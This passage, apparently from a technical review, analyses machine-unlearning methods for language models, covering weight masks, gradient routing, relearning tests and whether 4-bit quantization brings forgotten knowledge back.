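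In Llama, three random regions reproduced the layer outputs about as well as the oracle region did, with similar trade-offs between forgetting and retention, even though the oracle mask should have an advantage. The two models differ only in the value vectors trained in step 2, so restoring the old vectors would match every layer exactly, while a random region may not allow an exact match.

For example, suppose step 2 changed one neuron's value vector by d but didn't change the value vectors of two other neurons, A and B.

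| Neuron | Activation on a forget token | Activation on a retained token |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron trained in step 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

Each neuron adds its activation times its value vector to the layer's output, so the training added 2d on the forget token and nothing on the retained token. Changing A's value vector by −2d and B's by d adds −2d on the forget token, which cancels the stored change. On the retained token, it adds −d from A and d from B, which cancel. The layer's output on both tokens is then the same as before step 2, although the neuron that learned the fact hasn't changed.

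A random 10% of Llama's value vectors is about 1,430 per layer. That is generally enough to correct the output exactly for up to about 1,430 tokens with unrelated activation patterns, and approximately for more tokens if their patterns overlap. The correction could fail on text that activates the neurons in a new combination.

The random mask also leaves the forget data in the model. It adds a correction on top, and further training might weaken that correction and bring the data back. Lee and colleagues didn't test for this, so their results concern selectivity only.

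The oracle mask doesn't necessarily erase the data either. Restoring the old value vectors would give perfect unlearning, but the mask only identifies which vectors to change, not their old values. If NPO had found those values, MU95 would be close to zero. In the best case it was −8.56, about seven orders of magnitude short of the usual threshold of −1.3. Knowing the site would be much more useful with a saved copy of the weights from before the model learned the forget set, but the owner of an ordinary model rarely has a copy that differs only in that respect.

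The oracle mask didn't protect retained knowledge because Step 1 trained all the weights on the retained authors. The oracle and random regions therefore probably hold about the same amount of that knowledge, so freezing everything outside either region protects about the same amount.

The experiment may not represent models that learned everything together. With NPO on Llama, the random mask had an AUES of 0.625 in this experiment, compared with 0.529 when the model had learned all the authors at once. The learning rates differed slightly, but the forget set seems easier to remove, even by changing the wrong weights, when the model learned it last and in few weights.

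### LACUNA's oracle

OracleGrad, the oracle method from Boglioni and colleagues, trains with gradient difference and lets only the planted forget weights change. These are 15% of the weights that LACUNA's masks could cover. On the email task with the 1B model, OracleGrad's localization precision was 0.915. This score is a consequence of the mask rather than a finding, since the mask stops all other weights from changing. It would be 1 if every planted weight had changed, and 0.915 if about 17% of them had ended exactly where they started, perhaps because rounding erased small updates.

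The table compares OracleGrad with the three existing methods on email addresses. It gives the share of answer tokens each model still predicted correctly and the change in MMLU accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | Forget set, 1B | Forget set, 7B | Retain set, 7B | MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 |
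| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |

OracleGrad's biggest advantage is that it preserves general ability better than SimNPO. Across the four fields, SimNPO lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5. But OracleGrad didn't always make the model forget the most. On phone numbers, the 7B model still got 11.0% of the tokens right after OracleGrad, compared with 1.1% after SimNPO.

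MemFlex matches OracleGrad on every 7B measure in the table, but it damaged the model's knowledge of the retained data in a way the table does not show. After MemFlex, the correct tokens were still the model's top choices, but the probability it gave to the retained answers rounds to zero, compared with 99.9% after OracleGrad.

### Bringing the forgotten data back

To test whether the forgetting would last, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on the details of other invented people, whom the model had also memorised but who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then prompted the model in 200 different attempts and counted a profile as leaked if any attempt produced the correct detail.

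The leakage rates appear only in charts. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked least. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the 7B model, which Boglioni and colleagues treat as an isolated exception.

These exceptions matter because phone and licence numbers are the hardest details to guess. An email address can often be guessed from a person's name, so a model might produce the right one without having memorised it. If a model that had memorised nothing about a person had a 0.5% chance of guessing the address on each attempt, it would have a 63% chance of producing it at least once in 200 independent attempts. Running the attack on a model that was not trained on the profiles would show how many leaks are guesses.

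Guessing might also explain why mostly the same email addresses leaked after SimNPO and OracleGrad. But it can't explain why exactly the same driver's licence details also leaked after both methods in one comparison. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that some profiles are harder to forget.

Like LACUNA's instruction tuning, the attack trains only the last two layers. This leaves the planted weights unchanged and makes the last layers better at turning what remains in the model into answers. The attack is therefore a sensible way to check whether unlearning removed a detail or only stopped the model from outputting it.

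But the attack may favour OracleGrad for a reason unrelated to storage. SimNPO can change every layer, so it may partly suppress the answers in the last two layers, where the attack can undo the suppression directly. OracleGrad can't change those layers. Any mask that covers only the earlier layers would have the same advantage, even if it missed every planted weight.

### The control that LACUNA lacks

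Testing whether OracleGrad worked because of the location of its update would require running gradient difference with a random mask of the same size, and preferably also with no mask. Boglioni and colleagues report neither comparison. The "UnMask control" in their appendix is only the reference they use to score weight changes.

OracleGrad can therefore be compared only with methods that differ from it in several ways. On the 1B model, for example, SimNPO weighted its forget loss 300 times as heavily as its retain loss, while OracleGrad weighted its own five times as heavily. The two forget losses are on different scales, so these ratios aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large could easily affect how much damage each method does.

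The size of the mask could also explain part of OracleGrad's advantage. With AdamW, an update to 15% of the weights is at first about 39% as long as a full-parameter update at the same learning rate (√0.15 ≈ 0.39). On the 7B model, OracleGrad also used half SimNPO's learning rate. A shorter update would probably damage general ability less, whichever weights it changed.

The leaks on the 1B model also don't show that location matters. For email addresses, the less a method had forgotten before the attack, the more it leaked. AlphaEdit had left 63.2% of the tokens intact and OracleGrad only 1.6%, so AlphaEdit would probably leak more regardless of where it changed the model.

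The 7B results are better evidence. MemFlex and OracleGrad had forgotten the email addresses equally well before the attack, but MemFlex leaked more afterwards. Their objectives seem similar, since MemFlex's settings include a negative factor for the forget loss and a positive one for the retain loss, as in gradient difference. However, MemFlex trained for 20 epochs and OracleGrad for 200, and the longer training may have erased the addresses more thoroughly. The phone number results conflict with the email results, because MemFlex leaked no phone numbers even though its localization precision was 0.500.

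LACUNA's design also makes retention easy for an oracle mask. The retained profiles were planted in separate weights, which OracleGrad keeps frozen. The weights it can change hold many details about roughly 600 people, but each test targets only one detail about each of 100 people. A method could erase everything in those weights and still keep all the retained answers, provided it left general ability intact. Boglioni and colleagues don't report whether the other details in those weights survived. In a real deletion request, the facts to be removed would usually share weights with knowledge worth keeping, as they did in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

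The two experiments are compatible. Lee and colleagues provide good evidence that the right location doesn't improve selectivity when retained knowledge is spread throughout the model. LACUNA suggests that the right location might improve robustness, but can't separate the effect of location from the effects of the mask's size and the training settings.

LACUNA could provide the missing control with little extra work. About 70% of the weights it could mask hold no planted profiles, so one could draw a random 15% from these and train them with gradient difference. This mask would match the oracle mask in size and layers and leave the retained profiles' weights frozen. If OracleGrad still leaked less after equal tuning, it would most likely be because it changed the weights that store the data. One could run a similar test on Lee and colleagues' models by fine-tuning the oracle and random versions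 on other text and comparing how much of the forget set returns.

### Choosing the storage site before training

To remove knowledge from a trained model, an unlearning method has to find which weights to change and what values to give them. Training can avoid both problems if it puts the unwanted knowledge in a separate part of the model and teaches the rest to work without it. Setting that part to zero then removes the knowledge.

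Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to do this by masking gradients during training. The mask depends on the text, so different texts can train different parts of the model. In its simplest form, the method replaces a layer's output h with

m ⊙ h + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(h)

where stop(h) has the same value as h but lets no gradient through. The two terms add up to h for any mask, so the model's predictions stay the same. If h is (2, 5) and m is (1, 0), the output is still (2, 5), but the gradient flows back only through the first number. A mask can also contain fractions, which weaken the gradient instead of blocking it.

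For unlearning, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate. They add new neurons to some layers and train the whole model from scratch. On selected tokens in the forget texts, they reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes to below zero, so that mainly the new neurons learn. After training, they delete the new neurons and briefly fine-tune the model on the retain set to repair any damage.

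The procedure was tested on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about a fifth of the total. When only some of these stories were labelled, the procedure beat every method in the comparison, including data filtering, which removes the labelled stories and trains only on the rest. It also reportedly works on a model with 0.7 billion parameters.

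Routing can beat filtering even when both use the same labels. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption, in which the chosen part of the model also learns from related texts that have no label. In one experiment, they routed the learning for the token "California" to a single coordinate of the model's internal vectors. Afterwards, tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also closely aligned with that coordinate, although no mask had applied to them.

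A likely reason is that a neuron's value vector gets a larger gradient when the neuron is more active. Once some neurons have learned to respond to stories about forests, they are also active on unlabelled forest stories, so they receive larger updates from them. They also make those stories easier to predict, which leaves less for the other neurons to learn. This doesn't help a filter, because it lets every unlabelled story through and the whole model learns from them.

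### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant called selective gradient masking. The method reserves some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the unwanted knowledge, and treats each training text according to its label.

| Training text | What the method does | What the text trains |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Sets the gradient to zero outside the reserved part | Only the reserved part |
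| Labelled as wanted | Switches the reserved part off while the model reads the text | Only the rest of the model |
| No label | Trains as usual | The whole model |

Switching off the reserved part trains the rest of the model to work without it. After training, the method sets all the reserved weights to zero.

This variant also blocks updates that the earlier method misses. Cloud and colleagues mask the gradient at a neuron's activation, which keeps the unwanted material from updating the neuron's input weights. But the gradient for the neuron's value vector comes directly from the layer's output and doesn't pass through the activation, so the unwanted material can still update that vector. Shilov and colleagues mask the gradients of the weights, which blocks both updates.

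The first experiment used a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and the goal was to remove the Spanish. In each layer, one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons were reserved for Spanish. Whenever some of the Spanish stories lacked a label, the method removed more Spanish than either filtering or the earlier form of gradient routing. The resulting model predicted English better than the one trained with gradient routing, but worse than the one trained on filtered data.

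In a more realistic test, they removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on the English Wikipedia, using labels from a classifier. They compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of performance on other topics, masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. However, training with masking took about 6% more computation to reach the same general knowledge.

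Filters for hazardous material make many mistakes in practice. Shilov and colleagues cite a biology filter that catches 98% of hazardous documents. However, only 44% of what it removes is hazardous, and it discards over 8% of the training data. A method that tolerates missing labels could use a less aggressive filter and leave uncertain documents unlabelled.

They also fine-tuned the finished models on biology to see how quickly the knowledge came back. The table shows how much biology text each model needed to predict biology as well as a model that never had that knowledge removed.

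| Method | Tokens of biology text |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The filters are the most useful comparison, since a model trained on filtered data has learned little biology. Selective gradient masking resisted relearning as well as the strict filter, so the reserved part must have contained most of the model's biology knowledge. The sevenfold advantage over RMU is harder to attribute to location, because RMU started from a model that had learned biology throughout its weights. RMU also changes how the model represents biology text, while selective gradient masking deletes part of the model.

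Neither routing method can help with a model that has already had ordinary training, because its knowledge is not in a reserved part. Developers also have to choose the categories before training. That is feasible for a broad subject such as hazardous biology, but not for a person who asks a year later to have their details removed. Reserving one part for all personal data wouldn't solve this, since deleting that part would remove everyone's details.

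It may be possible to create a known storage site after training. Shilov and colleagues describe a related method, Redirection for Erasing Memory, that moves unwanted knowledge into neurons added to a trained model. They report that it works even when only half of the unwanted examples are labeled.

It is also uncertain how well routing works in large models. Shilov and colleagues found that the rest of the model learned less from unlabelled Spanish stories as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but even the 0.7-billion-parameter model that Cloud and colleagues trained is about a tenth the size of the 7-billion-parameter models in most of the masking experiments.

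## Do masked updates resist relearning and quantization?

A mask may make forgetting last longer if it lets unlearning change the weights that store the unwanted knowledge. If it freezes those weights instead, unlearning can only hide the knowledge, and later fine-tuning may bring it back because it can change every weight. Quantization may also undo unlearning, without further training, because it rounds every weight and can erase the changes unlearning made if they are small.

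### What a relearning test measures

A relearning test fine-tunes an unlearned model a little further and measures how much forgotten knowledge comes back. If the extra training includes the tested facts, the model may be learning them anew rather than recovering them. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by retraining on half of the forgotten facts and testing on the other half.

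Suppose a model knows which sports 64 athletes play, and unlearning leaves this knowledge in place but adds one obstacle that blocks all 64 answers. Training the model on 32 of the athletes can remove the obstacle, which also restores the other 32 answers. If unlearning had erased each fact, training on 32 athletes would not restore the rest.

Comparing methods also requires retraining each model by the same amount. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) does this and draws conclusions only about how the methods rank, since a longer attack would recover more forgotten knowledge from every model. The models should have forgotten equally well before retraining, so *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares saved models with nearly identical accuracy on the forget set.

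*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) instead divides each model's recovery by the most it could have recovered. If unlearning lowers the probability of an answer from 0.9 to 0.1 and retraining raises it to 0.3, the model has recovered 0.2 of a possible 0.8, or 25%.

Robustness also depends on the retraining data. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a model can look robust after training on retain data alone, yet recover most of the forgotten content once the training includes forget data. Selective unlearning methods can also fail to resist retraining. When *RepSelect* (2026) tested the unlearning of harmful tendencies, several methods were about as selective as its own before retraining but had almost no resistance to retraining.

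### Looking a fact up and expressing it

Guo and colleagues divide the recall of a fact into two stages. As the model reads an athlete's name, early feed-forward layers look up the athlete's sport and add that information to the internal vectors. Later components extract the information and turn it into an answer. Editing the later stage leaves the information in the vectors, and the model might still extract it another way. The team therefore expected edits to the lookup stage to last longer.

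To find the lookup layers for sports facts, they trained linear probes to read an athlete's sport from the vectors after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose fastest in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they selected the feed-forward parts of those layers. Probes don't work for CounterFact, a dataset of more varied facts, because the answers don't fall into a few classes. For that dataset, they first found the components that act directly on the output, then selected the feed-forward layers that affect the answer most through those components.

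Causal tracing scores components by their effect on the final output, and attribution patching is a faster approximation of it. Attribution patching favoured later feed-forward layers in all three models. Causal tracing mostly did too, though it also selected some lookup layers, especially in Gemma-2-9B. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the extraction stage's feed-forward layers and 9% of those in the lookup layers. Causal tracing selected 30% and 36%, respectively. All of these masks select whole components, such as a feed-forward matrix or the weights of an attention head, whereas SalUn and WAGLE select single weights.

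In the main relearning test, Guo and colleagues taught each model false sports for 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained it on the true answers for half of them. This retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information about the other half when causal tracing had chosen the components to edit, but only about 20% when the edit was in the lookup layers. These figures are averages over the three models.

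The gap is large, but it mostly reflects how poor the causal-tracing mask was. The appendix calls four baselines "competitive" with the lookup layers under the same retraining: a full-parameter update, random components, all feed-forward layers and random feed-forward layers. The random masks did well even though the team tuned the learning rate for the lookup layers and reused settings from other masks for the random ones.

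The 20% score is also hard to interpret as erasure. The dataset has three sports, so a model that had no information about the athletes and guessed one of the three would be right about a third of the time. The lower score suggests the model still tended to give the false answer it had learned.

The other relearning tests showed no clear difference between the methods. For example, when the task was to change every basketball player's sport, retraining on half of the players restored all the answers with every mask, as expected when all the facts share one answer. On CounterFact, the model regained no more than 7% accuracy with any mask.

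Changing the question format gave clearer results. The table shows what happened when the team unlearned every basketball player's sport and then asked the model about it in multiple-choice form. Lower is better in the first two columns, and random guessing among the four options would score 25% in the second.

| Components trained | Original format | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
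| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Full update | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

With attribution patching, the model stopped giving the answers in one format but still gave them in the other. The full-parameter update and the update to all feed-forward layers didn't have this problem. Both brought the multiple-choice score close to chance or below it, so the lookup layers' lead over them matters less than it seems to. The random mask barely unlearned anything in the original format, so its results can't show whether forgetting carries over between formats.

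Choosing the lookup layers helped more for replacing an athlete's sport with a false one. On multiple-choice questions, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40% more often than models edited elsewhere, including those with random masks.

Guo and colleagues also used probes to check what knowledge remained in the edited models. After edits chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching, the probes could still read the original sport from early layers almost perfectly. They found it least often after edits to the lookup layers. These results are useful evidence that the first kind of edit hides knowledge, but weaker evidence that edits to the lookup layers remove it, because the team had used the same kind of probe to choose those layers.

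### Allowing only updates that help both losses

Disruption masking doesn't look for a storage site. At every step, it updates a weight only if the forget and retain gradients have the same sign. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, write the rule as

g = g_u if sign(g_u) = sign(g_r), and 0 otherwise

where g_u is the gradient of the unlearning loss and g_r is a running average of retain gradients. In the five-weight example from earlier, the signs agree for weights 1, 2 and 5. Updating those three in one plain gradient step gives 62% of the reduction in forget loss from updating all five, and the retain loss falls too. The rule blocks weight 4, which alone accounts for 35% of the possible reduction.

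The signs agree for about half the weights, so the density is roughly 50% at each step, though far more weights may change over a whole run.

MUDMAN combines this mask with two other components. The first is a copy of the model, which MUDMAN trains on the forget set and uses to compute the unlearning gradient. Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning only makes the unwanted knowledge dormant. Dormant parts of a network produce almost no gradient, so unlearning can't erase them. Training the copy makes them active again. The second component is normalization, which keeps the overall size of the unlearning gradient constant when it would otherwise shrink.

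The MUDMAN experiments used Pythia-14M, SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B. One task was to forget how to write Python, and another was to forget biology that might help someone make a weapon. For every version of the method, an automated search tried hundreds of settings. Each trial had a fixed amount of unlearning followed by a fixed amount of relearning, and the search chose settings by the result after relearning. It rejected any trial that reduced retained performance by more than a small margin, which was one percentage point on MMLU for the biology task. This design is much fairer than comparing each method at its default settings.

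MUDMAN beat TAR, an earlier method that also trains an adversarial copy, by a reported 40%. Sondej and colleagues left out TAR's first step to match the two methods' setups. Removing disruption masking hurt performance most, and the mask accounts for most of the gain over TAR. The other two components helped less consistently. In some settings, removing one of them slightly improved the result, though never significantly. All three helped on WMDP's biology questions.

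Normalization clearly helped in one further test. After Pythia-14M unlearned Python and then relearned it for 300 steps, its forget loss was 8.51 with normalization and 4.80 without. A higher loss means less of the skill came back.

The mask probably helps because the limit on damage is fixed, so when each step harms retained knowledge less, the method can push the forget loss further before reaching that limit. A random mask can't do this because it blocks helpful and harmful updates equally often. The ablations don't test a random mask, and they also don't show that the models have lost the biology or Python knowledge. The relearning trained the models on the same kind of data that the test measured, and the search picked settings that resisted this attack. Sondej and colleagues acknowledge that settling whether the knowledge is gone would take a test like Guo and colleagues', with separate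 facts for retraining and testing.

Several of their smaller experiments bear on the masks in earlier sections:

- Scoring retain gradients by absolute value, as ratio methods do, worked less well than comparing signs.
- A more accurate retain gradient improved results, but averaging the forget gradient over many batches did not.
- A gradient computed once from the original model worked about as well as the full method at first, then became outdated, which supports the earlier worry about masks fixed before training.

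Sondej and colleagues also found that unlearning worked best on the matrix whose output goes into a feed-forward layer's activation function. They suggest that only this matrix can switch a neuron off, and that a neuron that is off passes back almost no gradient, which makes it hard for later training to turn it on again. Updating the matrices that contain the value vectors damaged general performance so much that it was better to freeze them. Lee and colleagues' masks select these value vectors, so comparisons restricted to them may miss the part of the layer where forgetting lasts best.

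If this explanation is right, though, part of MUDMAN's robustness comes from making knowledge hard to reach rather than erasing it, because a switched-off neuron's value vector is still in the model.

### Equal relearning budgets in 2026

No study from 2026 seems to have compared a scored mask, a random mask of the same density and a full-parameter update under the same relearning budget. Guo and colleagues' appendix comes closest, but it masks whole components, has only one informative task and uses borrowed settings for its random masks. LACUNA's oracle mask leaked least in most tests, but that experiment did not include a random mask.

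*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares update rules under an equal budget. It unlearns 10% of a dataset, retrains each model on a random tenth of the forget set, and tracks extraction strength. For every objective, updates that treat each weight matrix as a whole ended with less recovery than AdamW's updates, which treat each entry separately. With NPO, the whole-matrix version stayed close to a model that had never seen the forget set. The form of an update can therefore affect how well forgetting withstands relearning, even without a mask.

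The same procedure would work for masks if the three versions started with equal forgetting and equal utility. As with LACUNA, it would also need a model that never saw the forget set, to show how much of the apparent recovery is guesswork.

### How rounding undoes unlearning

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest point on a grid. With a grid spacing of 0.1, a weight of 0.312 becomes 0.3. If unlearning moves the weight to 0.308, it still rounds to 0.3, so quantization erases the change. If unlearning moves it to 0.232 instead, it rounds to 0.2, so the quantized model still reflects the update.

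The spacing depends on the number of bits and on the largest weight in a group that shares one grid. With N bits, it is

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 0.8, the spacing between quantized values is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. At 8 bits, 0.312 rounds to 0.3125 and 0.308 rounds to 0.30625, so even the small change survives quantization.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of quantization on MUSE, a benchmark with one task on BBC news articles and another on the Harry Potter novels, which uses a fan wiki as the retain set. The paper tested gradient ascent and NPO with two ways of protecting retained knowledge, on models with 7 billion parameters. The unlearned models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after quantization to 4 bits. Quantization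 to 8 bits barely changed the results. Two more advanced 4-bit methods, which use sample text to reduce rounding errors, restored about as much knowledge as simple rounding.

Gradient ascent without a retain loss seemed immune to quantization only because it had destroyed the model. The model trained with NPO and no retain loss had also lost all measured knowledge of the news articles, both those it was meant to forget and those it was meant to keep, but rounding its weights to 4 bits brought back part of both. This fits the explanation that rounding moves a model's weights back near their original values.

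A weight's rounded value can change even if the weight moves by less than the grid spacing, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues say. With a spacing of 0.1, a move from 0.251 to 0.249 is enough, because it crosses the boundary at 0.25. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, a change of 0.004 takes about 4% of them across, and each of their rounded values jumps by 0.1. The average change stays the same, but a few large jumps replace many small, coordinated movements. The experiments suggest that these jumps are usually a poor substitute.

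### Larger steps in fewer modules

AdamW moves each unfrozen weight by about the learning rate at each step, so freezing most of a model doesn't make the other weights move further. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight moves at most about 0.001 in 100 steps. If the quantization grid spacing is 0.01, at most about 10% of the unfrozen weights will cross a rounding boundary. At ten times the learning rate, nearly all of them could.

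SURE, Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy, raises the learning rate tenfold, from 0.00001 to 0.0001. Such large steps can damage the model and bias it towards the retain data, so SURE updates only some modules, such as individual attention heads or feed-forward blocks. It scores each module by the norm of its forget-loss gradient, a coarser version of SalUn's score, and selects the top 1%, 5% or 10%.

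The gradient's length adds up contributions from every weight in the module, so larger modules tend to score higher. In Llama 2 7B, a feed-forward block has about 64 times as many weights as an attention head. If their gradients had entries of the same typical size, the block would score about eight times as high. Dividing the length by the square root of the number of weights would remove this bias.

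The table shows results on the Harry Potter novels. Verbatim recall measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the novel's text, and the knowledge scores come from questions about the novels and the fan wiki. The KL versions preserve retained knowledge by keeping the model's predictions close to the original model's, and the others use the ordinary retain loss.

| Method | Verbatim recall, full precision | Verbatim recall, 4 bits | Knowledge of the novels, 4 bits | Retained knowledge, 4 bits |
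|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 85.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 24.1 | 62.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 17.9 | 33.7 | 51.9 |
| Gradient difference + SURE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 46.2 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 23.8 | 75.6 | 34.6 | 51.3 |
| Gradient ascent with KL + SURE | 16.6 | 16.4 | 28.4 | 35.5 |
| NPO with retain loss | 3.2 | 66.0 | 31.9 | 53.2 |
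| NPO with retain loss + SURE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| NPO with KL | 22.6 | 70.9 | 34.2 | 50.4 |
| NPO with KL + SURE | 17.6 | 16.1 | 36.9 | 34.9 |

SURE stopped verbatim recall from returning in all four cases, but it did less to stop knowledge from returning. With NPO and KL, the quantized model answered questions about the novels as well as a quantized model that had never unlearned them. Scores for retained knowledge were 6 to 16 points lower than with the same objective without SURE. With gradient difference, accuracy on a test of truthful answers fell from 35.1% to 0.2%, even at full precision. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SURE is very sensitive to its settings.

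Three of the four full-precision baselines differ from those in the paper's main table, so they need some caution. For example, gradient ascent with KL has a verbatim score of 23.8 here but 13.0 in the main table. The 4-bit scores are the same in both, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison after quantization.

SURE changes the learning rate and the mask together, so the table doesn't show the effect of each one alone. Zhang and colleagues say that the learning rate makes the forgetting survive quantization and the mask limits the damage. If so, random modules trained at the same rate might resist quantization just as well. A fair test of the saliency score would measure whether training random modules does more damage than training the modules the score selects.

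Other ways of restricting an update also help. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) freezes the original weights, trains LoRA's add-on matrices and merges them into the model before rounding. At 4 bits, this preserved forgetting better than training all the weights. LoRA limits the form of the change without scoring any weights. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead looks for a solution where small changes to the weights don't undo the forgetting, so that rounding errors do less harm.

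### Selecting whole layers

FOM-UL, from *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026), scores each layer by dividing the norm of its forget gradient by the norm of its retain gradient plus a small constant. It computes these scores once, from the original model, and starts unlearning with the highest-scoring layers. If the model can still recite the forget set after a round of unlearning, FOM-UL adds the next layer and continues. Besides using the forget and retain losses, the training pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's.

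They tested it on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B. The table converts their scores to a scale of 0 to 100. The LUNAR method redirects a model's internal activations.

| Method | Verbatim recall, full precision | Verbatim recall, 4 bits | Retained knowledge, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with retain loss | 20.6 | 36.8 | 20.0 |
| SURE with NPO | 16.0 | 24.2 | 18.0 |
| LUNAR | 12.8 | 38.8 | 17.0 |
| FOM-UL | 12.4 | 24.4 | 20.4 |

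At 4 bits, FOM-UL keeps slightly more of the knowledge it should retain than SURE does, but it doesn't forget more. Quantization roughly doubles its verbatim recall and raises SURE's by half. FOM-UL forgets better than SURE before quantization but loses more of that forgetting, so the figures don't support the claim that its way of choosing layers protects against quantization better than SURE's.

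Ranjan and colleagues attribute FOM-UL's robustness to larger changes in the selected layers. They report that 5.6% of the updated weights moved by at least half the spacing of the quantization grid, compared with 2.8% for SURE and 0.9% for NPO. But they also report a median change of 1.18 times half the spacing, which would mean that more than half the weights moved by at least half the spacing, so the two figures can't both describe a typical layer. The measure is also imperfect, because a weight can move more than half the spacing and still round to the same value. With a spacing of 0.1, for example, 0.26 and 0.32 both round to 0.3.

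Other inconsistencies make the results harder to trust. The paper's text gives a residual memorization rate of 1.22% for FOM-UL at 4 bits, while the table gives 24.4 on the same scale. The original model has identical scores on news articles, novels and a privacy benchmark, which is very unlikely for separate measurements. FOM-UL reportedly trains 7 million weights in Llama 2 7B by unfreezing some matrices in the selected layers, but the smallest of those matrices has about 17 million weights.

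Ranjan and colleagues tested layer choice by training either four high-scoring layers from the middle and end of the model or the first four layers. Verbatim recall was 14.2 with the high-scoring layers and 48.0 with the first four. Retained knowledge was also much better with the high-scoring layers, at 29.1 against 20.5. The choice of layers can therefore matter a great deal, although four random layers would be a better control than a deliberately poor choice.

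The result also seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues, whose most durable edits were in early layers, but the tests differ. Recall at full precision shows whether a model still gives the answer, and changing later layers may effectively prevent that. FOM-UL did resist hostile prompts better than competing methods, with 11.6% of the prompts recovering a forgotten answer, compared with 16.5% for SURE. But further training can repair a changed layer, which a prompt can't do. Retraining FOM-UL's models on half of the forgotten facts and testing them on the other half would show whether changing the later layers had erased the knowledge or only blocked it.
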